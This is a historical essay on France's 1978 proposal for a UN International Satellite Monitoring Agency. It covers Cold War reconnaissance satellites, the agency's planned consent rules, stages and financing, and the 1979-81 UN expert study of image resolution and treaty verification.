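# The International Satellite Monitoring Agency: France's 1978 Proposal and Why It Was Never Created

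## Satellite verification before the French proposal

France proposed the International Satellite Monitoring Agency (ISMA) to the United Nations in May 1978, but governments never created it. The agency would have used observation satellites to check whether states were keeping disarmament agreements and to establish the facts in international crises. By 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union had been photographing each other's territory from orbit for well over a decade. Each tolerated the other's satellites, and no other state had anything comparable. France wanted all other states to be able to take part in satellite monitoring.

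### What reconnaissance satellites could see

A reconnaissance satellite is a military satellite that photographs the ground in detail. The early ones used film, which a capsule carried back to earth for analysts to study. Richelson (2007), in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, a collection of declassified papers, dates the first American success to August 1960, when a satellite from the CIA's CORONA programme returned more imagery of the Soviet Union on a one-day mission than American U-2 spy planes had collected in four years of flights. The programme's most useful product for arms control was a count of Soviet ballistic missiles, which was exact according to the Center for the Study of National Reconnaissance (2012), a US government history office.

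How much a picture reveals depends on its ground resolution, which is roughly the size of the smallest object the image can show. A smaller number means a sharper image. At a resolution of 5 metres, a car about 4.5 metres long is at best a single speck, and an analyst could not tell it from a shed. A bomber about 40 metres long is eight specks long, enough to show that a large aircraft is on the airfield but very little about its type. At 0.5 metres, the car is nine specks long and three or four wide, so an analyst can tell it from a lorry. The bomber is eighty specks long, and its engines begin to show.

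A satellite with a fixed supply of film covers far less territory when it takes finer pictures. Improving the resolution from 5 metres to 0.5 metres means recording ten times as many points in each direction, or a hundred times as many for the same patch of ground. The United States therefore built two kinds of satellite. CORONA photographed wide swaths, but too coarsely for analysts to learn all they wanted about particular weapons and installations, so in 1960 President Eisenhower also approved GAMBIT, a programme for high-resolution pictures.

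Outsiders could only guess how sharp the best images were. The 1963 edition of a Soviet book on military strategy cited an American estimate of 2 metres, according to a survey of Soviet writing by US analysts that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which managed the American satellites, later declassified. In August 1978 the *Washington Post* reported that a satellite could identify makes of car and read their number plates, a story that the naval journal *Proceedings* (1980) repeated. The number-plate claim is hard to believe. The strokes of the characters on a plate are about a centimetre wide, so reading them would take a resolution of about a centimetre, and a plate faces sideways while the camera looks down.

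Only the two largest powers could afford film satellites. A state needed rockets able to lift heavy cameras, a way to bring film back intact, trained interpreters, and the money to keep launching, because a satellite could take no more pictures once its film ran out. American officials estimated that Soviet satellites of the early 1960s weighed around 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). In a debate on outer space recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1291st Meeting* (1962), the British delegate, Sir Patrick Dean, said that only the United States or the Soviet Union could make the greatest achievements in space, and perhaps only the two working together.

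### From Open Skies to tolerated satellites

The first serious offer of mutual observation involved aeroplanes. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The plan, which was meant to make it hard to prepare a large surprise attack in secret, became known as Open Skies, a name reused for a 1992 treaty on observation flights. According to *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987), a study of proposals for international surveillance, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, promised to give the plan sympathetic study, but Nikita Khrushchev, who held the real power, told Eisenhower at the same conference that it was a "bald espionage plot". Many people at the time thought the offer was meant to embarrass Moscow,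 but the historian W. W. Rostow, whose account Dorn follows, argued that Eisenhower was sincere.

Khrushchev said that Western inspectors would find the Soviet Union's "vulnerable places" and help the West choose when to attack. His objection had some logic. The Soviet Union was a closed society that hid the location of its forces, so it would have given up more secrecy than the United States in an exchange of photographs on equal terms.

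While the diplomats argued about aircraft, a few Americans were considering satellites under international control. Richard Leghorn, an Air Force reconnaissance specialist, suggested in 1955 that future reconnaissance satellites should work on behalf of the United Nations. In July 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated how other countries would react if Washington put its satellites at the UN's disposal. Later that year, at a Geneva conference on surprise attack, the Western governments officially proposed using satellites to verify arms control agreements. They had in mind a 115-kilogram satellite with a resolution of 5 metres, flying at about 200 kilometres, and an International Disarmament Organization under the UN that would run its own facilities independently of both superpowers. A study group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a US research centre, also looked at an international satellite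 organisation but dropped the idea because it expected the cost to match that of the defence establishment. Dorn, who reports this, gives no figures to support this judgement.

The idea of sharing reconnaissance satellites came before any of them worked. The first pictures came back in 1960, and from then on countries at the UN argued about whether such satellites were legal.

When American balloons drifted over Soviet territory in 1956, Soviet writers claimed that a state's sovereignty extends upwards without limit. On that theory, Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, violated the sovereignty of every country it crossed after the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957. As an American lawyer observed in a paper from the NRO archive, Soviet lawyers needed a new doctrine that would permit Sputnik and forbid spying. They settled on one that judged a flight by its purpose, so that states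 were free to use space but not to gather intelligence from it. The American answer was that purpose did not matter, because observing from space was like observing from the high seas, which belong to nobody. Nor could anyone separate military photographs from civilian ones, so a ban on the first would have to cover the second. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* (1963) also argued that, in an age of nuclear rockets, the United States had a right to know about warlike preparations inside a closed society.

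In private, American officials were less sure of their legal position. "There is, strictly speaking, no settled regime of law governing activities in outer space," they wrote in an internal paper that appears in CSIS's *NSC Action 2454* (2019). The legal case for observation satellites would have to rest on analogies and on whatever practice emerged.

Moscow tried to settle the question in its own favour in September 1962, when it submitted a draft declaration of principles to the UN's outer space committee. Under the draft's eighth point, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962), using satellites to collect intelligence over foreign territory was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". The committee's members had agreed to work without voting, so neither side could impose its principles on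 the other, and they reached no agreement. That December the Hungarian delegate, Károly Csatorday, attacked the United States in the General Assembly's First Committee for up to twenty spy satellite launches, a figure he took from the press. He added that if Washington believed it had a right to spy on other countries, it had to accept that they had the same right.

The quarrel ended more or less on those terms. In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, was still asking for the ban (*Russia Proposes World Space Pact*, Papers Past). On 3 July the CIA director, John McCone, told the secretary of state that his agency had "good reproductions" of Soviet satellite images. *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood, 2015) calls the remark puzzling because it suggests a CIA capability that historians had not known of. The same month Khrushchev told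 the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that the Soviet Union was photographing the United States, and offered to show him some of the pictures. On 9 September the Soviet delegate spoke in the committee's legal subcommittee without making the usual objection to espionage satellites. In December the General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space that did not mention reconnaissance.

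Moscow is usually said to have given way because it now had satellites of its own to protect. The timing fits, but the evidence is American inference, and tentative. The CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964), a top-secret memorandum for the secretaries of state and defence and other senior officials, says that the new attitude "may result in part" from Soviet experience with reconnaissance satellites. It also attributes Moscow's tolerance of the American flights to the lack of any feasible way to stop them. The aviation writer Philip Klass, whom Dorn quotes, believed that some Kremlin leaders had also come to see the harm in too much secrecy. In the late 1950s Americans had wrongly believed that they were behind in missiles, and the Soviet Union had then faced the American response. These explanations are compatible, and this evidence does not show which mattered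 most.

Nor did Moscow formally concede the point. According to the 1964 memorandum, it had "relaxed (but not abandoned)" its demand for a ban. In a later paper released by the NRO, at least one American official still worried that the Soviet Union might gather enough support for an embarrassing attack on satellite reconnaissance at the UN. The Open Skies plan that Eisenhower proposed in 1955 was never agreed, and no blueprints were exchanged. But a study by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attached to the 1964 memorandum, noted that American satellites now provided, in effect, the coverage he had asked for.

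### National technical means and the 1972 agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union made their toleration of each other's reconnaissance satellites a written rule in May 1972, when they concluded the first agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited offensive missile launchers. Both depended on national technical means of verification, the negotiators' term for the satellites, radars and listening posts with which a state checks by itself whether others keep a treaty. Reconnaissance satellites were the most important of these for counting missiles, though analysts often needed the other sources to interpret the photographs.

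The rules take up three short paragraphs, which are nearly the same in both agreements. Each party uses the national technical means at its disposal "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Each undertakes not to interfere with the other's means when they are used in that manner, which in practice ruled out attacking or blinding its satellites. Each also undertakes not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. Under the text of the Interim Agreement reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), this last promise did not require either side to change its current practices in building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so.

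Neither agreement mentions satellites in these paragraphs. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, as published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, refers only to "national technical means", a term the negotiators left vague. While the treaty was still in draft, an American official noted in a memorandum, since declassified by the NRO, that the two delegations had not specifically discussed what national means consisted of or which principles of international law they had in mind. Washington planned to put its own interpretation on the record, and Soviet officials at working level had at first agreed to say nothing when it did. An internal NRO history credits the Soviet side with the word "technical", which it describes as a word that "could mean so little or so much". The vagueness suited both governments. Washington did not officially admit until 1978 that it had reconnaissance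 satellites, and Moscow could accept being photographed without withdrawing its old claim that the practice was illegal.

An article in The Space Review on treaty verification in these years finds little early scepticism on the American side about checking arms treaties by satellite. It also finds signs that by the early 1970s some people overestimated what the satellites could do. The people who built and operated the satellites were more worried.

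The pledge of non-interference bound only the United States and the Soviet Union and covered only their own equipment. It would not have protected a satellite belonging to France or the United Nations. If either side suspected a breach, it raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two had set up together. No other state had a seat there or any right to see the photographs. In the 1960s the United States did brief its closest allies on its satellites, sometimes through the president himself, partly to win their support in the UN debates, but it chose whom to tell and how much.

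By early 1978, the Soviet Union and the United States could each count the other's missile silos, while countries such as Austria, Nigeria and France had to take their word for the result. Many governments resented this. In 1979 one of them, almost certainly Austria, wrote to the UN Secretary-General to complain that "almost all States" were excluded from observing the nuclear forces that endangered them all, and that this caused distrust of the powers that alone could "verify each other's nuclear activities". Dorn attributes the letter to Australia, but his list of the governments that replied includes Austria and not Australia.

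## The 1978 memorandum: how the agency would have worked

France answered this resentment with a formal proposal in the first half of 1978. Its president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had ordered a review of disarmament policy the previous summer, and on 25 January his ministers approved the outline published in the *Déclaration du gouvernement français sur le désarmement* (1978). They wanted disarmament to proceed with the help of all states, "under the control of all" and for the benefit of all. The French word *contrôle* means checking more than commanding, so the phrase meant that every state should have a part in verification. The ministers reasoned that disarmament was impossible without checks, and that checks were worth little without international supervision. Satellites had opened new possibilities, and France would propose a world agency to make them available to everyone.

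Giscard used the same formula on 25 May, when he proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly's special session on disarmament. Five days later his delegation filed a memorandum describing it. In the memorandum, the French government (1978) requested only a committee of experts to study the idea and report to the General Assembly in late 1979. It outlined the agency in 39 short paragraphs, and France promised to provide the details of the agency's statute later. The special session merely noted the proposal in its Final Document, according to the foreword to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* (1983).

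### Two functions and their consent rules

The memorandum set separate rules for the agency's two tasks, monitoring agreements and investigating particular situations in which one state felt threatened by another.

For agreements already in force, the French government proposed that the agency first list existing treaties and work out which of them satellites could help to check, given the weapons and promises involved. The agency would then have offered its services to the parties and started work only if they all accepted, on terms they settled together. Either the United States or the Soviet Union could therefore have refused monitoring of the 1972 ABM Treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, had roughly a hundred parties by then, and any one of them could have blocked monitoring.

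Including the agency in future agreements looked easier, because it would have drafted standard clauses that states could have copied into new treaties. Regional security organisations might also have been able to call on it. But a state that disliked the agency could still have refused to sign a treaty containing such a clause, so consent would have been needed when the treaty was drafted instead of while it was in force.

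French officials wrote in the memorandum that where a treaty already provided for national monitoring, the agency's measures "would be of the same category". If both superpowers had accepted the agency as a monitor of the 1972 ABM Treaty, it could perhaps have claimed for its own satellites the protection from interference that the treaty gave only to American and Soviet ones. The French did not spell this out, and it was never tested.

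### A suspected violation, step by step

A hypothetical case shows how the rules on investigations would have worked. States A and B have agreed to keep tanks out of a strip of land along their border. They signed before the agency existed and never accepted its offer to monitor the agreement. Refugees now tell A that B has moved a hundred tanks into the strip.

Under the French government's rules, A could have reported the matter to the agency if it had good reason to believe that B was breaking an agreement between them, or that B's conduct endangered A's security. The agency would then have needed B's consent before doing anything. If B really had tanks in the strip, it could have refused, or taken a week to consider the request and withdrawn the tanks in the meantime. An innocent B might also have refused, because satellite pictures of the strip could show A the airfields and depots nearby.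 A would therefore have learned little from a refusal.

A could also have gone to the UN Security Council. Article 34 of the UN Charter lets the council investigate any dispute or situation that might lead to international friction, and the memorandum did not require B's consent when the council made the request. But the five permanent members can veto any council decision that is not purely procedural, and governments have disagreed about whether opening an inquiry is procedural. A state that is party to the dispute has to abstain on such questions, but an ally protecting it does not. If B had been a Soviet ally, the Soviet Union might have blocked the inquiry, and the United States might have done the same for one of its allies.

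The consent rule was much stricter than the practice of the superpowers, whose satellites were photographing other countries in 1978 without their consent. The international lawyer R. J. Dupuy pointed out this contrast in *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency for the Control of Satellites* (1984). (This is NASA's translation of a text he wrote in French in 1981, and "control of satellites" in the title should read "monitoring satellites".) Dupuy claimed that no state had told the two powers that their constant observation violated its sovereignty. That is too sweeping, since Soviet and Hungarian diplomats had made similar complaints in the early 1960s, but by 1981 governments had largely stopped objecting. Dupuy suggested that they may have tolerated the satellites because the two powers did not share the pictures.

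If he was right, France had a hard problem, because the agency was meant to share pictures and could not have relied on states' tolerance of secret ones. Dupuy asked whether it would really injure a state's sovereignty more if a UN agency held the same images and released them to states with a legitimate security interest, even without the consent of the country photographed, but he left the question open. In the memorandum, France had settled it in favour of the observed state, at least when the request came from another state.

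### From borrowed pictures to its own satellites

Even with B's consent, the agency would have needed pictures of the strip, and at first it would have had no satellites. The French government proposed building the agency in three stages because space technology was expensive and complex. The UN's experts later estimated the cost.

In stage 1 the agency would have run a centre to process images supplied by states with satellites. Its own staff would have interpreted the images, which France thought necessary to give the agency some autonomy. In stage 2 it would have built receiving stations linked directly to those states' satellites, and in stage 3 it would have had its own satellites. Its statute was to set the timing of the stages, and the agency's functions could have grown along with its equipment.

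In stage 1, the agency would have depended entirely on the United States and the Soviet Union for images. France acknowledged in its memorandum that only these two countries had satellite information, and that they observed whatever places they chose for as long as they chose. It wrote that procedures for handing over images "could be worked out in agreement with those States", but it proposed no duty to supply anything and no penalty for refusing.

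With its own interpreters, the agency would not have had to rely on the satellite owners to identify what the images showed, but the owners could still have chosen which images to send. If B had been an American ally, for example, Moscow might have supplied images of B's tanks while Washington claimed that clouds had covered the area all week. Rivalry between the two owners could have produced some evidence in such a case, but each would have released images when they embarrassed the other side, and the agency could not have checked what either had left out. If neither superpower had wanted the facts known, the interpreters would have had no relevant images to examine.

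With its own receiving stations, the agency would have got the images before the owner could sort through them on the ground. The owner would still have decided where the satellite pointed and when it transmitted, and the stations would have been useless for satellites that still used film. Dupuy listed several ways around these problems in the French plans. The agency could have set up a closed network to collect data from many kinds of satellite. It could have used national stations like those that served Landsat, the American civilian satellites for surveying natural resources, though the images would have been only as good as the owner agreed to share. Or it could have relied on a single system, such as SPOT, the civilian observation satellite that France was building.

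The agency could not have chosen what to photograph until it had its own satellites. Its early years would therefore have been the most precarious, because it would have had to do useful work in stage 1 to convince governments to pay for satellites, and two states could have prevented it from doing any.

France was ready to let satellite owners withhold their best images and sensitive technical details, but Dupuy still saw no reason for them to give the world "information that confers on them an undeniable primacy". He thought they might share it with allies on a matter that concerned those allies. He called full cooperation by every satellite power a cheap but utopian assumption. He also ruled out the opposite case, in which every owner refused, and suggested that France or Europe might supply images later. In his view, the plan could work without the superpowers, but only if other states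 paid a great deal more.

### Membership, money and disputes

The French government wanted the agency to be a specialised agency of the United Nations, like the World Health Organization, with its own founding treaty, members and budget, and linked to the UN by agreement. Any member of the UN or of another specialised agency could have joined. The agency would have had an assembly of all members, a smaller body with "balanced representation of all regions of the world", and a technical staff to process and analyse the images.

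Dupuy singled out autonomy as an advantage of making the body a specialised agency. He also mentioned other options, including a technical office under the General Assembly, the Security Council or the Secretary-General. Under the Security Council, vetoes could have blocked the agency's everyday work. A specialised agency would have avoided those vetoes, but it would have needed a new treaty, which no state could have been forced to join. The superpowers could therefore have stayed out and withheld their satellite images.

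The agency would have had three sources of income. Members would have made compulsory contributions under rules like those of the UN budget. States could have made voluntary contributions, and equipment lent by those with satellites might have counted towards these. The agency could also have charged for services, particularly to the parties to a treaty that it monitored. France gave no figures. It also did not address the fact that, under rules like the UN's, the largest contributor would have been the United States, which paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget at the time and already had better pictures than the agency could offer.

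Dupuy saw a related difficulty in voting, for which the memorandum contained no rule. If every state had one vote and a few states paid most of the bill, the majority could have adopted programmes that it could not carry out without the minority's money. He thought that members would have to consider weighting votes by financial contribution, which would have strengthened the rich states whose dominance the agency was supposed to reduce.

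France proposed arbitration, handled by a standing committee, for disputes between states or between a state and the agency that other peaceful means had failed to settle. An arbitrator could have decided, for instance, whether the agency had exceeded its powers by photographing B's airfields as well as the strip. Arbitration would have been of little use in stage 1, because a satellite owner that had never promised to supply images would have broken no rule by withholding them.

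### Who would have received the results

The memorandum did not specify who could see which of the agency's findings. The French government wrote of giving interested parties information "that they were entitled to demand" and of using it only for the agency's own tasks. Dupuy discussed the matter at length, drawing on a June 1979 working paper by the French member of the UN's expert group.

Under that paper, the agency would have issued reports in plain language on such matters as the size of a military movement, the type of equipment or whether a demilitarised zone was still empty. It would not have handed out raw images, because most states lacked the skills to interpret them and equal access would have favoured the few with trained analysts. The paper also provided for an archive of earlier images, so that analysts could compare the border strip in a crisis with how it looked in quiet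 times. Members would have consented to these pictures when they joined.

The agency could have sent its reports only to the parties concerned, and to the Security Council in a crisis, or it could have sent them to every member. Dupuy thought this choice was the most serious problem. He compared it to a dispute in the UN's outer space committee over satellite surveys of natural resources. Eastern bloc governments and some in the Third World wanted limits on distribution, to protect each country's sovereignty over its resources. The United States, Britain, Sweden and others wanted the data spread as widely as possible, partly because restrictions would favour the states that already had it. Dupuy doubted that the argument for openness about natural resources also applied to military information. He expected most countries to want information about their neighbours but to object, on grounds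 of sovereignty, when the agency distributed information about them.

Dupuy also insisted on a narrow role for the agency. It would have reported facts and left other UN bodies to decide whether they amounted to a violation and whether to impose sanctions. Analysts can read the same image in several ways, and their conclusions need confirmation on the ground or from another source, so he treated satellite data as grounds for presumption, not proof. In the invented case, the agency might have reported about a hundred vehicles in the strip that were probably tanks, and B could have replied that they were tractors. Someone would then have had to go and look. Dupuy gave that task to a political body, most naturally the Security Council, so the veto would have come back into the process when the evidence needed confirming.

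### Where the idea came from

By 1978 people had been suggesting international reconnaissance satellites for more than twenty years. Dorn, himself an advocate of the idea, gives much of the credit to an American couple, Howard Kurtz, an engineer and former Air Force officer, and Harriet Kurtz, an ordained minister. From the mid-1950s they campaigned for new international bodies that would use modern technology to keep the peace, including a cooperative that would pool satellite data for all nations. At a Stanford University symposium in 1963, the magazine editor Martin Waldman urged the UN to act quickly, because other satellite programmes would appear and the interests behind them might then keep it out. In 1967 an American lawyer, Jerome Morenoff, designed a United Nations Reconnaissance Agency.

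A senior UN official who admired the Kurtzes passed some of their papers to the French government before 1978. Dorn concludes that the French proposal may be partly due to them. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because it doesn't establish that anyone who worked on the proposal read the papers. In their statement of January 1978, the French ministers credited no outside source.

The idea may also have reached the French government through scientists. Pugwash, a movement that brings together researchers from East and West to discuss questions of war and peace, held its 26th conference in August 1976 at Mühlhausen in East Germany. Participants discussed a satellite system whose data would be open to everyone (Pugwash 1976). Some of them, including Chayes, published a one-page article, "A Surveillance Satellite for All", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1977. According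 to a later Pugwash newsletter (Pugwash 1980), the movement had discussed the idea some years before Giscard introduced it at the UN. The article could have influenced the French review, which began in the summer of 1977, but these accounts don't prove that it did.

The French plan also differed a good deal from the scientists' idea. As Dorn describes the article, it called for a group of willing nations to set up a system that would watch the military activities of all countries and regularly send the data to the UN. Such a group would not have needed the superpowers' pictures or the consent of the countries it observed, but it would have had to pay for its own satellites from the start. France wanted an organisation that was open to all states, started with borrowed pictures and acted mostly when the states concerned agreed. This made the agency cheaper to start and less alarming to governments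 with secrets, but it also made the agency's success depend on the two superpowers, which gained least from it.

### What France stood to gain

The agency was part of a wider French programme to reduce the superpowers' control over disarmament. In January 1978 the French government also said it would propose a new negotiating body to replace the Geneva disarmament committee, a fund for the benefit of all mankind financed by a tax on excessive armaments, and a conference on weapons in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. Its ministers declared that the world could no longer be equated with the superpowers or their blocs. They expected the United States and the Soviet Union to make significant nuclear cuts, while France kept its own nuclear force at whatever level it judged necessary to be credible.

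On 8 June, two weeks after Giscard's speech, the foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, told parliament that French diplomacy served to secure the country's independence and to maintain "son rôle et son rang", its role and its rank (*Journal officiel de la République française*, Assemblée nationale, 1978). He also argued that détente, the easing of tension between East and West, should not depend only on relations between Washington and Moscow. An agency that gave other states a share in verification fitted this policy closely. The consent rules also suited France, a nuclear power with installations to protect. Like any other state, it could have refused an investigation, and it had a veto in the Security Council.

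France also had an industrial interest in satellites. In February 1981 Hubert Curien, the head of the French space agency, told a colloquium that SPOT was in production and that a military counterpart would follow, according to *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head* (1981). He suggested that an international observation agency could begin by training its staff on images from existing civilian satellites, though he stressed that this was his own opinion and not an official proposal. An agency that bought images, or eventually satellites, would have been a natural customer for French equipment. In a 1982 brief to the Canadian parliament, quoted by Dorn, members of Science for Peace who supported the proposal wrote that it coincided with a French wish to develop satellite technology, and that they found this degree of self-interest acceptable.

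The proposal could still have been sincere, since a government can want both wider verification and a market for its satellites. Curien's remarks are also weak evidence of what Giscard had in mind in 1978, because they date from three years after the memorandum. But they help explain why France was willing to begin with borrowed images. It expected to own an observation satellite within a few years, and then the two superpowers would no longer have been the only possible suppliers.

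The memorandum shows that France did not ask the United States or the Soviet Union to accept inspections against their will. Each could have kept the agency away from their bilateral treaties, refused an investigation of its own territory and declined to provide any photographs. A legal obligation to submit to inspection therefore cannot explain their objections or the agency's failure. The memorandum was written before they replied, so it cannot show what they did object to, or whether French officials expected them to agree. In its closing paragraphs the French government admitted that it was "well aware of the scope of this proposal and the questions raised by it" and left those questions to the experts.

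## The United Nations expert study, 1979 to 1981

In resolution 33/71 J of December 1978, the General Assembly asked Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim to study the technical, legal and financial implications of the agency, starting on 1 May 1979, with the help of the government experts France had asked for, according to the text that the United Nations printed with governments' replies to the proposal. The experts therefore had to work out whether the agency could function, whether it would be lawful and what it would cost, but not whether the United States and the Soviet Union would provide any satellite images.

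### The group and its work

Governments nominated the members of the Group of Experts, and Waldheim appointed them. Their chairman, Hubert Bortzmeyer, was a technical adviser at the French space agency, which was then developing SPOT. The United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979) contains the group's preliminary conclusions and lists its members, including an Indian space scientist, an engineer from the Yugoslav army's military institute, the surveyor who ran the Tunisian army's mapping, and several diplomats.

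Thirteen experts produced the final report. According to Dorn, the twelve besides Bortzmeyer came from Argentina, Austria, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Italy, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, Tunisia, Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) and Yugoslavia. France and Italy were in NATO and Romania was in the Warsaw Pact, but most of the experts came from countries in neither alliance. None of them was American, Soviet, British or Chinese.

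Four outsiders helped the group. Ivan Vlasic, a space lawyer in Canada, advised on the law, and Bhupendra Jasani, who worked in Sweden, advised on reconnaissance satellites. The third, a Mr Janssens, had taken part in a Pugwash seminar. The fourth, R. Perry, was a verification specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He was the group's nearest link to American expertise, but he took part only "in his personal capacity" and could not speak for the US government.

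The group first met in Geneva from 11 to 15 June 1979 and again from 10 to 14 September. On the last day Bortzmeyer sent Waldheim the group's unanimous preliminary conclusions. In two weeks of meetings the experts could do little more than sort the questions, and they recommended a full study by June 1981, in time for the committee preparing the General Assembly's second special session on disarmament. The Assembly agreed. The experts held three more sessions in 1980, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and also drew on a report from a Pugwash symposium held at Avignon that April. The Pugwash Newsletter (1980) called the Avignon results "an excellent first approximation" but warned against expecting quick implementation because of the great cost and other difficulties.

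The 120-page final report, *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency*, appeared on 6 August 1981. By Dorn's count, 46 pages cover the technology and two cover the finances. In her McGill University doctoral thesis, *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law*, Ushioda (1992) ranks the report among the best the UN has produced on verification. Vlasic supervised the thesis, so Ushioda was not a neutral judge, but she set out the experts' reasoning treaty by treaty and quoted their main conclusions.

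### How sharp the pictures had to be

The experts concluded in 1979 that the agency would need two kinds of image. To survey large areas, they wanted a ground resolution of 3 to 5 metres, enough to detect large weapon systems and facilities. To look closely at something already found, they wanted a resolution of about 0.5 metres, which would allow "a fairly correct description of most types of armaments".

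A later Canadian study offers a check on those numbers. In 1986 Spar Aerospace, under contract to the Canadian government, completed a design for a satellite to monitor armies in Europe. According to Dorn, the engineers estimated that a camera would need a resolution of 2 metres to detect a tank 4 metres wide. At 1 metre an analyst could tell whether the vehicle had tracks or wheels, at 0.5 metres recognise it as a tank, and at 25 centimetres identify the model.

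On those figures, area surveillance would have been useless for finding the hundred tanks in the invented dispute between states A and B, though it might have shown a new depot or a widened road near the border strip. A half-metre picture would have shown the tanks but perhaps not their model, which would matter if the two states had agreed to ban one model and allow another. The experts' standard was therefore reasonable for counting weapons but a little loose for identifying them.

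In 1979 very few satellites met this requirement. The experts wrote that close-look military satellites had a resolution better than 0.5 metres "according to available information", and that data from manoeuvrable satellites of this kind existed only in a few national systems. Civilian satellites were not good enough for observing crisis areas in detail or identifying weapons. The experts expected this to change, as they thought pressure from civilian users might well soon make civilian satellites nearly as capable as some military area-surveillance satellites. They also noted that more countries were learning to launch satellites and process images.

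The experts were right that civilian satellite images would improve, but they expected this to happen sooner than it did. France launched the first SPOT satellite in 1986, and its images had a resolution of 10 metres, according to Dorn (1986), in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*. A bomber 40 metres long would have been four pixels long in such an image. Five years after the final report, the best new civilian images were still at least twice as coarse as the experts' looser requirement and twenty times as coarse as the stricter one. Civilian images would have been too coarse for the main work of an agency that opened in the early 1980s, so it would have needed the superpowers' images or its own satellites.

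### Which treaties satellites could check

A satellite can verify a ban only if the banned items are visible from above. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and take months to build, so the two superpowers could count each other's. The experts stated in 1979 that satellites could not verify the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor.

The experts judged that satellites could help verify three other treaties but could not verify any of them alone: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground; the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the last two, which restrict who may have nuclear weapons, the agency would have had to work with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants and check their records. A satellite might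 have photographed an undeclared reactor, but it could not have shown whether someone inside a declared plant was diverting plutonium.

Ushioda rated all three treaties as technically feasible to monitor. She seems to have counted a treaty as feasible if satellites could make a useful contribution, whereas the experts asked whether satellites could complete the verification. The experts' test is better for judging how much the agency could have done by itself. Ushioda also assessed agreements that the preliminary report did not discuss individually. She thought satellites were suitable for monitoring the Antarctic Treaty and the superpowers' 1972 agreements, of only supplementary use for the Biological Weapons Convention, and almost useless for the 1977 convention against modifying the environment as a weapon.

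Even where the cameras would have worked, the agency would have needed a legal basis for monitoring each treaty. Amending the treaty was the obvious solution, but a slow one. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, gives the right of inspection only to its consultative parties, the states with a vote in running the treaty, and they can amend it only if all of them agree. The experts suggested that any consultative party could instead treat the agency's satellites as its own national technical means, so the treaty would not have to mention the agency. They made the same argument for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which has no verification clause and whose parties mostly had no satellites. The agency's founding treaty would have had to give members the right to use its satellites this way.

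| Agreement | What satellites could have done | The agency's legal way in |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Most of the checking | As the national means of a consultative party |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Part of the checking | As the national means of any party |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | Part of the checking | Agreements with the states concerned, or with the treaty's own organisation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Part of the checking | An agreement with the IAEA |
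| Biological Weapons Convention | A little, alongside other methods | A request from a party or the Security Council |
| Seabed Treaty | Nothing useful | Already open to UN procedures |
| 1972 US-Soviet agreements | Most of the checking | Consent of both governments |

The Seabed Treaty was legally the easiest for the agency to verify. Its parties may check compliance through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations", and Ushioda considered it the best suited to the agency for that reason. However, satellite cameras could not check compliance with it. The 1972 agreements presented the opposite problem, because satellites could clearly verify them but the two parties were already using satellites to do so without outside help.

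The experts' method of avoiding a treaty amendment also had a weakness. Ushioda concluded that the agency could monitor a country only with that country's consent, given in advance or case by case. The agency would have counted as national means under the treaty but lacked the main advantage of the superpowers' satellites, which could monitor without permission.

Ushioda proposed to soften this with a general consent clause in the founding treaty, under which every member, on joining, would agree to let the agency watch its territory in any crisis. State B could not then have stalled for a week while it moved its tanks, though it could have declined to join.

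### What satellites could do in a crisis

Crises are harder to monitor than treaty compliance because an army can cross a border overnight, whereas missile silos built in breach of a treaty stay in the ground for years. The experts wrote in 1979 that under favourable conditions manoeuvrable close-look satellites could detect changes in the strength and movements of land forces in time to report them. The satellites could also identify ships at sea and, within limits, count the aircraft at a base and identify their types. Ushioda lists tasks this would have allowed, including checking ceasefires, watching demilitarised zones and finding evidence of border violations or of preparations for an attack.

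The experts attached two conditions. Analysts would often need other information before reaching a firm conclusion, so satellite pictures would be "crucial and timely, though not exclusive". The agency would also have to react promptly, which depended on where its satellites were, how many it had, how well they could manoeuvre and how quickly its members could make decisions.

With only one satellite, the agency might have waited days for a pass over the right place, unless it used fuel to change the orbit. A low satellite circles the earth about sixteen times a day, and because the earth turns beneath it, it crosses the equator some 2,500 kilometres further west each time. A close-look camera photographs only a narrow strip on each pass. Ordinary cameras also need daylight and a clear sky, so if the border strip had been under cloud on the day of the pass, A would have had to wait for the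 next one.

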